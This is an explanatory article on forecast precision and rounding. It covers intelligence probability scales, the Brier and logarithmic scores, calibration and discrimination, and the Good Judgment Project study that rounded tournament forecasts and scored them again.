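# Do precise probability forecasts carry more information than rounded ones? Tournament evidence and AI catastrophe estimates

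## What a precise forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, that states how likely someone thinks an event is. Weather services publish such forecasts every day. In politics, war and technology, people more often use words such as "likely" or "a fair chance", and when they do give a number, it tends to be round. A precise forecast uses a finer scale, such as 12% instead of "about 10%". The extra precision may reflect something the forecaster knows, or it may be noise. Most of the evidence on this question comes from foreign policy forecasts. The answer also affects how to read the percentages that people now give for an AI catastrophe (an event caused by AI that kills at least 10% of humanity), which nobody can check against a record of past cases.

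Intelligence agencies have argued for decades about whether precise probabilities carry more information than rounded ones. Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook on intelligence has become the standard one according to Just Security's profile *Mark M. Lowenthal*, expressed the sceptical view in its 2006 edition. In a passage quoted in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), he asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and answered that the analyst "is back to relying on gut feeling". This view can be tested, because if the step from 60% to 70% records only a stronger feeling, events that analysts put at 70% should happen no more often than events they put at 60%. Friedman and his colleagues looked for such differences by rounding forecasts from a large tournament and rescoring them.

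Experts still disagree about how precisely intelligence analysts should state probabilities. A former analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, argues that even the seven official US probability terms make analysts "split hairs", and that four would be better. Friedman's book *War and Chance* instead argues that analysts should give a single figure such as "75 percent" rather than a range such as 70 to 85 percent. The CIA's *Review War and Chance* calls this more radical than the position of all but the keenest advocates of numbers. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, lists the reasons Canadian analysts gave for their reluctance to use numbers: they are hard to work out, they may mislead by looking more exact than they are, and managers could use them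 to grade the analyst.

### What vague words cost

The usual example of harm from vague wording is the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing of Cuban exiles organised by the CIA to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, evaluated the plan before President Kennedy approved the invasion. According to Friedman and colleagues, who take the story from a 1979 history by Wyden, the Chiefs privately put the probability of success at about 30% but told Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, later said that its drafters expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

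In their memorandum of 3 February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success" and no percentage. They also gave a "favorable assessment", with conditions, of the likelihood of initial military success, so Kennedy had more than one phrase to encourage him. They were judging an earlier version of the plan, with a landing near the town of Trinidad. Kennedy and his advisers discussed their evaluation on 8 February, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. It is hard to know how much the word "fair" contributed to the blunder, but the writer and reader do seem to have understood "a fair chance" differently, one as better than even odds and the other as worse.

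Other words are also ambiguous. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled such averages into a dictionary of 115 phrases, with about 336 ratings per phrase. But a reader can't tell from an average what probability a particular writer meant.

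All this supports using numbers, but not yet precise ones, since "about 30%" or "one in three" would have been enough to warn Kennedy. Numbers also have their own problems. In 2011 President Obama's advisers gave estimates from 35% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama wondered whether the figures "disguised uncertainty". *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft of the rounding study, also describes how the figures revealed a disagreement. The CIA had first written of a "strong possibility". When Obama pressed for something more definite, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60% and another official said 95%. Morell attributed the gap to the agency's mistake over Iraqi weapons, which had made him warier of circumstantial evidence.

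### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an analyst gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election and the candidate loses. The analyst may have judged badly, or may have judged well, since events with a 70% chance still fail about three times in ten. It takes a long record to tell which, because events that a good forecaster puts at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Across ten independent events with a 70% chance each, luck alone typically moves the observed share by about 14 percentage points, which is more than the gap in Lowenthal's example. Across 400 events, it moves the share by about 2 points.

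Scoring also requires a numerical forecast and a resolved question, meaning one whose outcome is known. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) point out in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that forecasts in words are difficult to score because it is unclear what would count as a good one.

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. The score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, and a forecast of 100% scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not.

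Writers calculate this score in different ways, so readers comparing published scores need to know which version each writer used. Some writers add the squared error on "it happens" to the squared error on "it does not happen", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. The 60% forecast then scores 0.32 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. Friedman and colleagues halve that sum. MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) also halves it, but reverses the sign so that higher scores are better.

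The Brier score is a proper score, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and one who says 60% can expect 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. Lowenthal's difference is therefore 0.01 points per forecast, which is real but easily hidden by luck.

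The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A perfect score is 0, and more negative scores are worse. The 60% forecast scores −0.51 if the event happens and −0.92 if it does not. The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. If one forecaster gives an event 99%, another gives it 99.9%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 100% scores minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they do later. MacKay thinks this is sometimes fair, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. Anyone who applies the score to real data still has to decide how to handle forecasts of 0% and 100%. Friedman and colleagues changed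 them to 1% and 99%.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination both improve a forecaster's score. Calibration means that events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Discrimination, which much of the literature calls "resolution", means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The invented record below covers ten events and two forecasters.

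| Event | Happened? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | no | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | yes | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | no | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | no | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 7 | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 8 | no | 80% | 80% |
| 9 | yes | 90% | 80% |
| 10 | yes | 90% | 80% |
| Brier score | | 0.168 | 0.160 |

B is perfectly calibrated, since one in five of the 20% events happened and four in five of the 80% events did. B also discriminates well. A third forecaster who said 50% for all ten events would also be perfectly calibrated, because five of them happened, but would show no discrimination and score 0.25. A fourth who said 40% for the first five events and 60% for the rest would sort them exactly as B does, but would score 0.20 because those probabilities are too close to 50%.

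These figures fit together through an identity that MacKay sets out for forecasts in groups, where every forecast in a group has the same value. With the sign turned so that lower is better, it reads:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of all events that happened. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no forecaster can change it. Discrimination is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and *f*. For B that is 0.3² = 0.09, because the groups came out at 20% and 80%. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the group's frequency. B has none, so B's score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The timid forecaster has the same discrimination but a calibration error of 0.2² = 0.04, so the score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.20.

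Forecaster A separates likely events from unlikely ones as well as B does, and A's forecasts average 20% in the unlikely group and 80% in the likely group, which matches how often those events happened. Within each group, though, A's extra precision carries no information. The unlikely event that happened and the likely event that did not each received neither the highest nor the lowest forecast in its group. The finer distinctions make A's score slightly worse. Ten events are far too few to judge a real forecaster, who might have been unlucky. Friedman and colleagues observe that official advice to use coarse language assumes that analysts, like A, can tell rough categories apart but cannot draw meaningful distinctions within them.

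Good average calibration does not rule this out. Moore and colleagues examined 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose volunteers forecast world events from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. Over the three years the study covered, forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, and training combined with teamwork cut the excess to 1%. This counts against the idea that such numbers are meaningless. But A's average confidence matches A's average accuracy exactly, so comparing averages cannot show whether the last digit carries information.

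### Precision, accuracy and confidence

Forecaster A in the table is more precise than B but less accurate. Precision is the number of different values a forecaster uses, six for A and two for B, while accuracy is how good the forecaster's score is. A single forecast therefore can't show how precise a forecaster is. A forecast of 70% may come from someone who considered 68% and 73% and rejected both, or from someone who uses only multiples of ten.

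People use the word "confidence" in two senses. In one sense, a confident forecast is one near 0 or 1, so 97% is more confident than 52%, although both are equally precise. In the other, confidence is how well founded the forecast is. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fair coin. Most people would put the probability of heads at 50% and be highly confident in that number. Intelligence agencies officially use the second sense. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive from the office that oversees the US agencies, ties confidence to the logic and evidence behind a judgment and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts likewise use a Probability Yardstick for likelihood and separate Analytical Confidence Ratings for confidence, according to *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (2025). *From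 Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) uses confidence to determine how far an analyst may move from the base rate, which is the frequency of the outcome in comparable cases. Better evidence and expertise allow a larger move.

Agencies are less strict in practice. In the US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The agencies used none of their own probability words in the key judgments. Readers will almost inevitably take "high" to mean more likely than "moderate", and Friedman and colleagues treat the terms that way when they compare scales.

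### The usual scales

Every way of expressing probability divides the scale into bins, and all forecasts in a bin get the same label. Friedman and colleagues compare four systems that foreign policy analysts use or could use. Phrases such as "we judge" or "we assess" indicate only that a statement is probably true, which makes two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, the official probability words make seven, and whole percentages from 0 to 100 make 101.

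| Scale | Bins | A 60% chance becomes | A 70% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We judge", "we assess" | 2 | probably true | probably true |
| Confidence levels, as equal thirds | 3 | moderate | high |
| Official US probability words | 7 | likely | likely |
| Whole percentages | 101 | 60% | 70% |

The three-bin scale separates the two only because a boundary happens to fall at 67%, and it gives 70% and 99% the same label. The seven terms in ODNI's directive cover ranges of unequal width: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%). Earlier US guidance had divided the scale into seven equal parts, and the 2015 revision narrowed the outer bins so that analysts could express extreme probabilities more exactly. Allies use slightly different boundaries. British intelligence,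 for example, ends "likely" at 75%, as the statistician Spiegelhalter notes.

American analysts have rarely expressed probabilities in numbers. A review cited in a 2015 draft by Friedman and colleagues found numbers in 4% of the key judgments in 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994. The official terms for probability also leave out the ends of the scale, with none for anything below 1%. Whole percentages are little better there, because a one-in-a-thousand risk has to be rounded to either 0% or 1%.

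## What rounding does to a forecast's score

The rounding loss is how much worse forecasts score after researchers round them. It depends on the rounding rule, how far rounding moves the forecasts and how well calibrated they were originally.

Suppose someone rounds a forecast of 12% to 10%. If the event happens, the Brier score gets worse, from (0.12 − 1)² = 0.7744 to (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. If the event does not happen, the score improves, from 0.0144 to 0.01. If the event really has a 12% chance, rounding improves the score 88% of the time. But each improvement is only 0.0044, while each loss is 0.0356, so rounding worsens the score by an average of 0.12 × 0.0356 − 0.88 × 0.0044 = 0.0004.

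The effect of rounding on any one forecast's score is therefore mostly luck. *precision of sets of forecasts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rounds invented sets of forecasts more and more coarsely. With only four forecasts in a set, the score went up and down, but with 2,000 the luck largely cancelled out and the score got steadily worse.

### The cost for a calibrated forecaster

The same calculation works for any forecast. If *p* is the forecast, *r* is its rounded value and *Y* is the outcome (1 or 0), the change in the Brier score is:

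(*r* − *Y*)² − (*p* − *Y*)² = (*r* − *p*)² + 2(*r* − *p*)(*p* − *Y*)

The term (*r* − *p*)² is the square of the distance that rounding moves the forecast, so it can never be negative. The other term, 2(*r* − *p*)(*p* − *Y*), can improve or worsen the score depending on the outcome. For a calibrated forecaster it averages zero, because *Y* averages *p* over all the events that received the forecast *p*. That leaves (*r* − *p*)², which for the 12% forecast is 0.02² = 0.0004, as before. Rounding therefore always makes a calibrated forecaster less accurate on average.

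If forecasts are spread evenly across a bin of width *w* and rounding moves each one to the middle, the average of (*r* − *p*)² is *w*²/12, so halving the bin width cuts the loss to a quarter. For comparison, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100% has a Brier score of 0.167 before rounding.

| Equal bins | Bin width | Rounding loss | Loss as a share of 0.167 |
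|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.009 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.021 | 12.5% |

Fine rounding worsens a forecast's score very little. Lewis (2023) writes in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that rounding percentages to tenths loses half the information. That is true if one counts digits, but in this example losing the digit worsens the Brier score by only half a percent.

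If forecasts are spread evenly across the scale, rounding them to bins of unequal width worsens the score more than rounding them to the same number of equal bins. The seven official US probability words would add about 0.0033 to the score, nearly twice as much as seven equal bins, because "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 percentage points. The narrow bins at the ends make up for this only if many of the forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

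### When rounding helps

Real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that a forecast *p* for an event with true probability *f* has an expected squared-error score of *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, so rounding *p* to *r* improves the expected score whenever *f* is closer to *r* than to *p*. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, but how often events with the same forecast occur can serve as a proxy.

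Suppose events a forecaster calls 2% happen 6% of the time. The lowest of seven equal bins runs from 0% to 14.3%, and its midpoint is 7.1%. Rounding 2% to 7.1% reduces the error from 4 percentage points to about 1, and the expected Brier score falls from 0.0580 to 0.0565. Rounding improves the expected score if the events happen more than 4.6% of the time, which is halfway between 2% and 7.1%.

This forecaster is overconfident, and rounding to the midpoint partly corrects that by pulling the forecast towards 50%. Friedman and colleagues define returns to precision so that they are negative when rounding improves the score, and they found some signs of this in ordinary forecasters' most extreme forecasts. But rounding is a crude correction because it gives 2% and 12% forecasts the same value. A forecaster who learned that these events happen 6% of the time could say 6%, which would score better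 than 7.1%.

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, describe binning as recalibration with a staircase function. They work out exactly what happens when a forecaster replaces each forecast with the average forecast in its bin. Averaged over the bins, the result is:

Change in Brier score = 2 × covariance − variance

The variance measures how much the forecasts within a bin differ from one another, and the covariance measures how much the outcomes rise with the forecasts. If events become one percentage point more frequent for every extra point in the forecast, the covariance equals the variance and rounding makes the score worse by that amount. If events become only half a point more frequent for every extra point, rounding doesn't change the score. So this kind of rounding helps only when frequencies rise less than half as fast as forecasts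 within the bins, which means even a quite badly calibrated forecaster can get a worse score by rounding.

Forecaster A in the invented ten-event record meets this condition. Within A's five low forecasts, and within the five high ones, events did not happen more often when the forecast was higher, so the covariance is zero. The variance is 0.008. Replacing A's low forecasts with 20% and the high ones with 80% makes them identical to B's and improves the score by that amount, from 0.168 to 0.160.

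Skilful forecasts, by contrast, can score worse when rounded. Stephenson and colleagues tested their formula on 4,928 forecasts of whether parts of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. The forecasts were based on seven climate models and had a Brier score of 0.19. Sorting them into a few bins worsened the score by up to 25%.

Rounding can also make a forecaster look better calibrated without adding any knowledge. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that replacing forecasts with their bin averages never increases calibration error, because errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out. If forecasts are too high for half the events in a bin and too low for the other half, they can look perfectly calibrated after binning. However, the binned forecasts discriminate less well between events, and their overall Brier score can be worse.

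### Noise in the last digit

Noise alone does not make rounding helpful, although people often defend round numbers by saying that the last digit is only noise. People's probability judgments are noisy. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people give different probabilities for the same event on different occasions, even when they have learned nothing new in between.

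Suppose a forecaster says 34%, but noise has shifted this number by two points from a sound underlying judgment of either 32% or 36%. Rounding to 30% leaves the error at two points if the judgment was 32%, but increases it to six points if it was 36%. If both are equally likely, rounding raises the average squared error from 0.0004 to 0.0020. The increase of 0.0016 is 0.04², the same amount by which rounding 34% to 30% would worsen the expected score of a calibrated forecaster with no noise.

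This happens because the direction of rounding depends on where the stated number falls between two round ones, not on the direction of the noise. If the underlying probabilities are spread evenly along the scale, rounding adds to the noise as often as it offsets it. The forecaster then incurs a rounding loss of *w*²/12 on top of the loss from the original noise.

The argument is weaker near the ends of the scale. A forecast of 1% can come from an underlying judgment of 5%, but not from one more than a percentage point lower, so noise tends to make very low forecasts too low on average. Rounding them up to 7.1% may therefore improve their score. Sanborn and colleagues report that judgments vary most near 50%, so noise is probably smaller near the ends.

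Noise can also matter if the underlying probabilities bunch around a central value, because very high and very low forecasts are then often due to noise. If the underlying probabilities and the noise both follow bell curves, rounding to bin averages helps once noise makes up more than half of the variance in the forecasts. Moving every forecast partway towards the central value would help more.

Rounding helps most when a forecaster has only a few distinct levels of probability in mind. Suppose someone can tell apart only 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, but states a number up to two percentage points away from the level they mean. Whichever number from 8% to 12% they state, the event happens 10% of the time. Rounding to the nearest ten removes these deviations and improves the Brier score by 0.0002 on average.

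Lewis argues that rounding would help only in a case like this and would otherwise shift forecasts arbitrarily. The levels would also have to line up with the rounding scale. If the same person's levels were 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, rounding to the nearest ten would turn a forecast between 13% and 17% into 10% or 20%, both five points off. That would worsen the score by 0.0023, more than ten times the gain in the favourable case. Lewis thinks it implausible that people share a set of evenly spaced levels and acquire more of them as they get better at forecasting. Ordinary error that shrinks with skill seems a more likely explanation.

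Even a forecaster who can distinguish only a few levels of probability may have good reason to use a number between them. Someone who can't decide between 10% and 15%, but leans towards 10%, might say 12%. If the right level is 10% in three out of five such cases and 15% in the other two, the events happen 12% of the time, so rounding to 10% discards information.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat nearby probabilities as the same. In *A Quantized Representation of Probability in the Brain* (Tee and Taylor, 2020), participants chose between a bet on one roulette wheel and a bet that required two or three wheels all to land on gold. They judged the chances by eye from how much of each wheel was gold. For 59 of 76 participants, the model that best fitted their choices had 16 levels of probability, each 6.25 percentage points wide, rather than a continuous scale. But quick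 visual judgments about roulette wheels may not resemble a forecast about an election that someone has researched for an hour. The 16 levels also don't line up with seven bins or with multiples of ten, so the result doesn't show that rounding to either scale would help.

Lewis goes too far, though, in writing that rounding "definitely shouldn't increase" accuracy. The argument works well for random noise, but the overconfident forecaster whose 2% forecasts come true 6% of the time has a consistent bias, which rounding can reduce.

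### Midpoints and nearest values

Researchers have used two rounding rules, which treat extreme forecasts very differently. Friedman and colleagues (2018) divide the scale into equal bins and move each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. They reason that a reader who knows only that a probability lies between 45% and 55% should expect 50%. Barbara Mellers, one of those colleagues, had earlier rounded forecasts to the nearest 0.05, according to an excerpt from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* on Econlib (2015).

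| Forecast | Midpoint of seven bins | Nearest 0.1 | Nearest 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 12% | 7.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 35.7% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 97% | 92.9% | 100% | 95% |

Midpoint and nearest-value rounding can lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecaster. Suppose events forecast at 2% happen 6% of the time. Rounding the forecast to the midpoint, 7.1%, improves the expected Brier score by 0.0015, which would suggest that the forecaster's precision is harmful. The same precision would seem useful under nearest-value rounding, because moving the forecast to 0% worsens the score by 0.0020.

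The reverse can happen with a forecaster who says 0% only for events that never happen. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 doesn't change this person's score, but rounding to 7.1% adds 0.0051 to it each time. Friedman and colleagues report that 19% of the forecasts in their data were exactly 0% or 100%. If all of those had been right, midpoint rounding of those forecasts alone would have added about 0.001 to the average Brier score. Part of a loss under midpoint rounding may therefore come from forecasters who were rightly certain, and that part is not evidence of whether they could tell 32% from 36%.

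The two rules also change different numbers of forecasts. In the same data, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points and another 25% were multiples of five. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 therefore leaves about three quarters of the forecasts unchanged, while moving them to the midpoints of seven bins changes all except those of exactly 50%. If the remaining 26% of forecasts were calibrated and were whole percentages spread evenly between the multiples of five, rounding to the nearest 0.05 would add about 0.00007 to the average score. That is a third of the loss in the table of equal bins, and researchers could easily fail to detect it.

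### Proportional and absolute losses

Friedman and colleagues report rounding losses as percentages. They calculate a group's average Brier score on each question before and after rounding, and divide the change by the original score, so a rise from 0.160 to 0.200 is a loss of 25%. They take the mean and median of these percentages across questions. Percentages make it easier to compare questions of different difficulty, but a small loss can look very large when the original score is close to zero.

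If an event does not happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7.1% raises the score to 0.0051, which is about thirteen times worse but an increase of only 0.0047. A forecast of 30% scores 0.0900, and rounding it to 35.7% raises the score to 0.1276. This is only 42% worse, but the increase of 0.0376 is eight times as large.

Averaging percentage changes can even reverse the result. Suppose rounding worsens a group's score on an easy question from 0.004 to 0.008 and improves its score on a hard one from 0.200 to 0.190. These changes are a 100% loss and a 5% gain, which average to a 47.5% loss. But the group's average score has improved, from 0.102 to 0.099. Medians across many questions are less affected by a few very easy ones, but they don't show the total change in accuracy either. MacKay warns of a related problem with "skill scores", which divide a score by a baseline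 that varies from place to place, so the same difference in skill counts for more in some places than in others.

A small change in the Brier score can still matter to someone making a decision. Lewis gives the example of estimating the value of famine prevention in South Sudan. If the estimate multiplies the probability of famine by other quantities, rounding 12% to 10% makes the result a sixth too low, although it worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. Replacing 2% with 7.1% would make the expected harm from a disaster 3.6 times as large.

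### The logarithmic score near 0% and 100%

The logarithmic score penalizes the same change in a forecast more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. For small changes, moving a calibrated forecast from *p* to *r* raises the expected loss by roughly (*r* − *p*)² divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), which follows from the penalties that MacKay compares. Moving a forecast from 50% to 51% raises the expected loss by about 0.0002, and moving one from 2% to 3% raises it by about 0.002, ten times as much. On the Brier score, both moves raise it by 0.0001.

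Rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns a 2% forecast into 0%, and if even one event rounded to 0% happens, the average logarithmic score falls to minus infinity. Rounding to the midpoints of seven equal bins avoids this because no forecast can end up below 7.1%. It also reduces the penalty for overconfident forecasters' worst mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, rounding the forecast to 7.1% improves the score from −4.6 to −2.6. If the event does not happen, rounding lowers the score only from −0.01 to −0.07.

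Overconfident forecasters can therefore benefit from rounding more easily under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score. Rounding 1% to 7.1% improves the logarithmic score if the events happen more than 3.2% of the time, and the Brier score if they happen more than 4.1% of the time. For a forecast of 0.1%, those thresholds are 1.7% for the logarithmic score and 3.6% for the Brier score.

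The results also depend on which number replaces a forecast of exactly 0%. Friedman and colleagues used 1%, so when an event forecast at 0% happened, rounding to 7.1% improved the score by about 2.0. If they had used 0.1%, the improvement would have been 4.3.

The post *precision of sets of forecasts* recommends against equal bins on the probability scale. A five-point bin groups 96% with 99.99999%, just as it groups 51% with 54.99999%, but the forecaster's expected error rate differs by a far larger factor in the first pair. The post instead uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%. It also favors adding random noise to the forecasts over rounding them, and measures how quickly the score worsens as the noise increases. A commenter outlined a proof that symmetric noise in log-odds always worsens the expected logarithmic score, and noted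 that this does not hold for the Brier score. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% remain a problem because their log-odds are infinite.

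## The Good Judgment Project rounding study

The main evidence on whether forecasters' extra digits carry information is a 2018 study in which Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts to coarser scales and scored them again. The forecasts came from 1,832 people answering 380 yes-or-no questions from 2011 to 2015. On average, the rounded forecasts scored worse on every scale. The loss was large with two or three bins and small with seven, except among the best forecasters, who lost much more.

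### The forecasts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, sponsored the tournament and chose questions that mattered to foreign policy, such as how likely a candidate was to win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. IARPA did not try to pick questions that suited statistical models, but each question had to be worded clearly enough for a judge to decide the outcome later. Much intelligence work does not meet that requirement. In a 2015 draft, Friedman and colleagues cite a sample of 2,897 Canadian intelligence forecasts in which a third of the predicted outcomes were too vague to score.

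The forecasters were volunteers with an average age of forty, of whom 83% were men and 74% were US citizens. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams, and gave a random subset an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. At the end of each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters", and most of them stayed ahead of the other participants in later years.

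Friedman and colleagues included only people who made at least 25 predictions in a year. They left out questions with more than two possible answers and the project's prediction market, where a trade mainly shows whether the trader thinks the price is too high or too low.

Participants could enter any percentage, and many used more values than an official word scale would allow. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average forecaster used 22 different values in the tournament's second year and 30 in each of the next two. A forecaster who used only multiples of five would have had at most 21 values to choose from.

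### How the test worked

The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. If a forecast lay on a boundary between bins, such as 50% with two bins, they rounded it up or down at random. The official 2015 probability terms don't cover 0% and 100%, so the researchers assigned those forecasts to the lowest and highest terms.

Suppose three people forecast 5%, 20% and 40% for an event that does not happen.

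| | Original | Two bins | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5% | 25% | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| Second person | 20% | 25% | 16.7% | 21.4% |
| Third person | 40% | 25% | 50% | 35.7% |
| Average Brier score | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.102 | 0.060 |
| Change from original | | −7% | +51% | −12% |

Rounding to three bins makes this group's score much worse, while rounding to two or seven improves it by lowering the third person's forecast. The result on a single question depends on where the bin boundaries fall and how the event turns out, so the researchers looked for a pattern across all 380 questions.

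They also treated each question, rather than each forecast, as a separate piece of evidence. If 500 people give an election result a 10% chance and it happens, they have all been wrong about the same event, and counting them as 500 independent failures would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. For each question, the researchers averaged each person's scores over time, using at most one forecast a day, then averaged across everyone in the group and calculated the percentage change after rounding. Averaging over time also gives less weight to forecasts entered just before a question closed. Scoring every forecast separately gave similar rounding losses but overstated the certainty of those losses.

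### The main result

The table gives the mean rounding loss across questions, with the median in brackets. Positive numbers mean that rounding made the forecasts less accurate.

| Group | Original Brier score | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Official words, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 (0.121) | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 (0.162) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
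| Trained teams | 0.136 (0.100) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

A two-bin scale corresponds to phrases such as "we judge", and a three-bin scale to low, moderate and high confidence. Rounding to either scale made every group less accurate, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. In the 2015 draft, which covered 288 questions, each scale worsened the group's score on 86% of questions. This is strong evidence that forecasters can do more than separate likely events from unlikely ones.

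The evidence against rounding to seven bins is weaker. With seven equal bins, the mean loss of 1.9% for all forecasters is not statistically significant, although the median loss of 1.2% is. For untrained individuals, the median loss of 0.2% is not significant either. Rounding to the official words caused smaller but more consistent losses, which are significant in every group. In the draft, it worsened the score on 72% of questions, compared with 68% for seven equal bins.

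Rounding to the official words reduced accuracy less on average because many of the forecasts were close to 0% or 100%, where the official bins are narrow. The bins are wider elsewhere, which made many other forecasts slightly worse.

Seven bins recovered most of the loss from cruder scales, though Friedman and colleagues write only that they recovered "some, but not all" of it. For all forecasters, moving from two bins to seven equal ones reduces the mean loss from 31.4% to 1.9%, a 94% reduction. For superforecasters the reduction is 93%. An agency that now writes "we judge" would therefore gain far more by using seven well-defined terms than by later replacing those terms with percentages. Superforecasters would still gain noticeably from the switch to percentages.

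### Why the means and medians differ

The superforecasters' mean loss of 562% cannot be the change in their overall accuracy. Their average Brier score was 0.093, and a 562% increase would raise it to 0.62. Rounding to two bins makes every forecast either 25% or 75%, so the worst possible score is 0.5625, which would require every forecast to be on the wrong side.

Very easy questions dominate this average of percentages. If every superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, rounding to 25% produces a loss of more than 15,000%. That one question would add about 41 percentage points to the mean across 380 questions. The superforecasters' median loss was 142%, so rounding still more than doubled their error on half the questions.

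If superforecasters were well calibrated, rounding could not raise their average Brier score by more than the square of the greatest distance it can move a forecast. Rounding to two bins could add at most 0.0625, taking the average from 0.093 to about 0.156, a 67% increase. Rounding to seven equal bins could add at most 0.0051, or about 5.5%, but the mean percentage loss in the table is 40.4%. The 40.4% figure is therefore good evidence that superforecasters' finer distinctions contained information, but it greatly exaggerates how much of their overall accuracy depended on those distinctions.

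In their published tests, Friedman and colleagues also rounded forecasts to the average forecast in each bin instead of the midpoint, so if most forecasts in the lowest bin were close to zero, the rounded value would be too. This answers much of the objection that midpoint rounding penalises people for being rightly certain. In the 2015 draft, this change reduced the losses from rounding for most groups but left them statistically significant.

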